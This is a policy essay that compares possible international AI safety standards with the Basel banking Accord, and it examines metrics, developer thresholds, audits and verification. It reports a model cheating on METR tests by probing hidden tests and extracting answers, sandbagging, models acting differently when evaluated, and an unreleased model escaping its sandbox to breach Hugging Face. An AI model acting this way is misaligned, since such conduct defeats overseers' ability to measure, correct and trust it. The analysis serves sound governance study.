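Two governments powerful enough to press a safety standard on others would still have to decide what developers must achieve. Bank regulators could use a capital ratio calculated from audited accounts. Accounting rules differed between countries, but officials in Tokyo could still work out how Japanese banks would fare under London's definition.

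AI has no equivalent of Basel's capital ratio, because nobody can express a model's dangers and a developer's safeguards in the same unit. Capital of $8 offsets $8 of losses on a loan, but nobody can say how many engineers watching a model would offset a given skill at hacking. Computing power and test scores indicate how dangerous a model might be, while required practices cover what the developer does about it. Developers try to connect the two with their own risk thresholds.

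### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer with 100,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about 29.

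Developers calculate these totals from their own records. A foreign government could check them better than it could check any other candidate measure, because large data centres are hard to hide and few companies make the chips. But counting chips gives only an upper limit on the totals, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions.

A developer can also improve a model without much more training, either by training a small model on a larger one's answers or by letting a model use more computing power on each answer. The second method resembles the guarantees that American banks sold in the 1980s, which added risk without affecting the official ratio.

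Better training methods also weaken a fixed compute limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a rule set at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Compute also doesn't measure a developer's safeguards. It is more useful for deciding which developers a standard covers, much as the Accord applied only to banks with significant international business.

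### Perplexity and other test scores

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which they called "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

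Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose the four tokens that actually come next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4.

Like a capital ratio, perplexity is a single number, but it depends on how the developer calculates it. If a second model splits the same passage into two longer tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability, its perplexity is 16, although it predicts the text equally well. Regulators could correct this by specifying the text and measuring perplexity per character, but a developer could still lower its score by training on similar text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*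 (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores over time, but they came from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

Tests of dangerous capabilities come closer to measuring what governments worry about, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. Developers run most of these tests, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and some independent groups run others.

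A bank always wanted to report a higher capital ratio, but an AI developer's incentives depend on the test. High scores help it advertise a model, though a high score on a dangerous-capability test could oblige it to delay the release. Testing the model without its best tools or prompts could lower the score, whether the developer did so deliberately or by accident. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, but it judged the resulting risk to be low. A model might also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a research priority.

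A foreign government can repeat these tests only if it has access to the model, preferably to a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Britain briefly expected to lose that access in 2026, and Washington and Beijing would be much less willing to grant it to each other.

### One model and three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and its results show how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

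GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
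| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

To see why the results differ, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If METR discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50% (three of six) and the horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours.

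The top of the widest interval is about five and a half years of work at 40 hours a week. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have narrowed the interval. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the results to bathroom scales that show 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

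METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. From these, it judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Experts can reasonably work this way, but a regulator would find it hard to turn such a judgement into a pass mark.

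The ratio of the Japanese bank in the earlier example could also be anywhere from 4% to 9.6%, depending on how much of its unrealised gains its supervisor let it count. The higher figure is 2.4 times the lower, whereas METR's figures differ by a factor of more than 20.

The cause of the gap matters more than its size. In 1987 the ministry knew how large its banks' gains were, and the negotiators were arguing over what share to count. They could settle on 45% and know roughly what each bank's ratio would be. METR faced a similar choice over whether to count cheating, but it also didn't know whether the model could have completed the tasks honestly. Governments could agree to count 45% of cheating attempts as successes, but they still wouldn't know that.

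In a safety standard, METR's usual rule could also exempt a model from extra safeguards because it cheated. Suppose the standard required those safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate would be well below the limit, partly because the model cheated. A standard would need to report cheating separately and treat frequent cheating as a reason for more safeguards, since a model that steals hidden answers is already ignoring its instructions.

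Even then, a low cheating rate could be misleading. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, and said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Bankers could also hide losses from examiners, but the loans themselves could not respond to being examined, as a model might.

Ordinary measurement error would also cause problems. METR estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A four-hour limit would have fallen inside that range, so two careful testers could have disagreed about whether the model passed.

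METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, and a foreign government would have even less reason to treat it that way.

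### The developers' own thresholds

Several AI developers have written policies that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. GovAI adds that these policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments could therefore start from these policies, as the Basel Committee could start from national capital rules.

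The table compares the risks for which three developers have thresholds. Google DeepMind's column reflects its Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in September 2025.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that work against their operators | Under research | Yes | Yes, provisionally |
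| Large-scale manipulation of people | Handled by other policies | No | Yes |

The developers agree most about weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a lower threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that help create new ones.

The developers agree less about automated research. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automation. Google DeepMind's is a model that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost as people. One of OpenAI's tests for its highest level is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024. A developer whose models tripled the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's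 threshold without meeting that OpenAI test.

OpenAI defines two levels of capability, High for those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

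In each case the developer judges whether a model has crossed the line. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on its risk assessments, with the board involved in some cases. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also found the threshold hard to define, and revised it in April and July. The July revision specified that AI tools would not trigger the threshold if they only offset a slowdown from other causes. This distinction makes sense for a company looking for the start of runaway progress, but an outsider would struggle to tell how fast the company would have advanced without its own tools.

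A developer can also change its thresholds or the duties attached to them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The new version of its framework let OpenAI release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the new version never specifies how much assurance the safeguards must provide. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI has since begun another revision because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

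Foreign officials can read these policies, but they cannot check a claim that a particular model is below a threshold. Anthropic plans to give outside reviewers nearly complete versions of its risk reports. It requires outside review only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

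### Required practices and outside audit

Governments could instead require developers to follow practices such as monitoring their models, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents, and have auditors check that they do. Some of this is already law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices met California's Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. A company that must satisfy both has reason to want the two sets of rules to match.

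An auditor can verify a practice more easily than a capability, because the developer's records show whether monitoring was running on a given day. But an audit of procedures can miss dangers in the models themselves. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions, for example, checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its models were safe. Chey found that Japanese banks complied with the Basel Accord only in appearance, and AI developers could do the same by running monitors whose warnings nobody reads.

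A safety rule that applies only to models their developer considers dangerous fails when the developer underestimates a model. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model because, by Pachocki's account, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring basic monitoring of every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

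OpenAI then required monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system checks every token and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing required.

If monitoring adds roughly 20% to the original computation, a ten-week training run would take 12 weeks on the same chips. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, but monitoring would then use a sixth of the total computation. A developer that adopted monitoring would lose two weeks to each competitor that didn't, which matters if its lead is only a couple of months.

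### Whether a core and a second class could work

An AI standard could copy the Accord's two tiers, with a core set of duties that all developers accept and a second set that each government or company decides for itself.

The obvious candidates for the core are chemical and biological weapons and automated research, which all three companies already recognise as risks, and cyberattacks. Each developer would have to show outside testers that its safeguards against these risks were adequate. The second class would cover risks on which there is less agreement, such as manipulation, and governments could accept developers' own assessments of these.

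Anthropic would then need a cyber threshold, and OpenAI might have to monitor more of its models. If a release had to wait for outside review, the 30 days that Anthropic proposes to give its reviewers would delay it by a month. Companies with fewer staff and less computing power would find these requirements harder to meet than the leaders would, so they might suspect the leaders of using the standard against them.

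The 1988 limit on weaker forms of capital has no direct equivalent for AI safety evidence. A bank could count tier 2 capital only up to the amount of its tier 1 capital, and the two could be compared because both were sums of money. An AI regulator cannot add up a laboratory test, a theoretical argument and a promise to monitor, and then require half of the total to be of the best kind. It could require at least one test by an outside body for each core risk, but that would set a minimum amount of evidence rather than a minimum level of safety.

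Core capital was also easier to agree on because every supervisor already accepted shareholders' equity as capital. Developers agree that automated AI research is dangerous, but they disagree about when it has begun. A common core for AI might therefore begin as a list of subjects and leave the thresholds until later, as the US–UK agreement left out the minimum ratio.

### Checking and testing across borders

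Governments are still far from being able to verify each other's claims about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six approaches that states could eventually combine. One builds security features into AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Using several at once would make cheating harder, because a government would have to defeat all of them. But many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

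Secrecy is a large part of the difficulty. A bank can publish its capital ratio without helping competitors much, but a model's parameters are its developer's main product and possibly a military asset. Inspectors would need to confirm that a developer followed the rules without learning how it builds its models.

Common testing has made more progress. In 2024 members of an international network of government AI institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on prompts, tools and the number of attempts, just as bank regulators agreed on similar details for swaps and credit lines. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are a harder problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that this behaviour was becoming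 more common and making pre-release tests less reliable.

METR noticed the same problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about being evaluated. METR concluded that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether it is only training models to evade monitoring, because traditional testing before release cannot show this.

The Basel Committee avoided this problem because its members relied on each bank's home supervisor. Britain and the United States might accept each other's AI tests in the same way, but the United States and China would probably want to check for themselves. A standard between them might have to start with what they could verify soonest, probably chips and large training runs rather than safeguards.

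### How quickly a standard would go out of date

Banks had almost four and a half years to meet the Accord, from July 1988 to the end of 1992. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6%, by GPT-6 Astra, about 14 months later. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had found errors and replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than danger, but if tests of dangerous capabilities became outdated as quickly, regulators would need about four successive tests during a transition as long as the Accord's.

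Regulators would have trouble keeping up if every government had to approve each change to the standard. The Basel Committee took more than three years to define general loan-loss reserves more precisely, and did not cover trading losses until 1997. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

One solution is for governments to agree only on the risks and the duties, and let a technical body choose the tests and revise them every few months. The governments would have to trust that body, because its choice of tests would determine which developers had to delay a model.

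Anthropic's approach requires a developer to make a strong argument that its model is safe, without specifying the tests in advance. This adapts better to change, but Anthropic warns that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A negotiated number is easier to compare but goes out of date sooner, so an AI standard would probably need both a few fixed duties and arguments that outside experts can challenge.

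### The case for a rough standard

The best argument for accepting an imperfect standard is that, if everyone had to follow it, a careful company could take the same precautions and lose less ground to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to weaken their precautions if competitors are less careful. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and says it lost ground when it paused training in September 2026.

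The Accord was crude too, but weak banks still raised their ratios, and regulators later corrected some of its faults. If the Committee had waited for a good measure of risk, it might have had no common minimum.

A rough AI standard could also trigger stricter private commitments. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own models until it does, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show catastrophic risk is contained. That evidence would be hard to get at present, but common audits could provide it.

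Mistakes in an AI safety standard could do much more harm than mistakes in the Accord. When banks exploited the Accord's risk weights, the likely result was larger losses, and governments could respond by putting in money and changing the rules. If an AI standard cleared a model that then helped someone start a pandemic, revising the standard would not undo the harm. Passing a model could also give governments false confidence, and a low international minimum could make it harder to defend stricter rules at home, as the SEC feared in 1992.

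These objections are stronger against a single pass mark than against minimum duties. A rule that requires every large developer to monitor its models, report incidents and admit outside testers does not certify any model as safe, and each country could still require more. Test scores could add to a developer's duties but never remove any, which would limit the damage from a score that was too low. Some of the monitoring would prove unnecessary, and it would take perhaps a fifth more computing for the work it covered. That is a substantial burden, but OpenAI has already accepted it for its most capable models without any assurance that its competitors will do the same.
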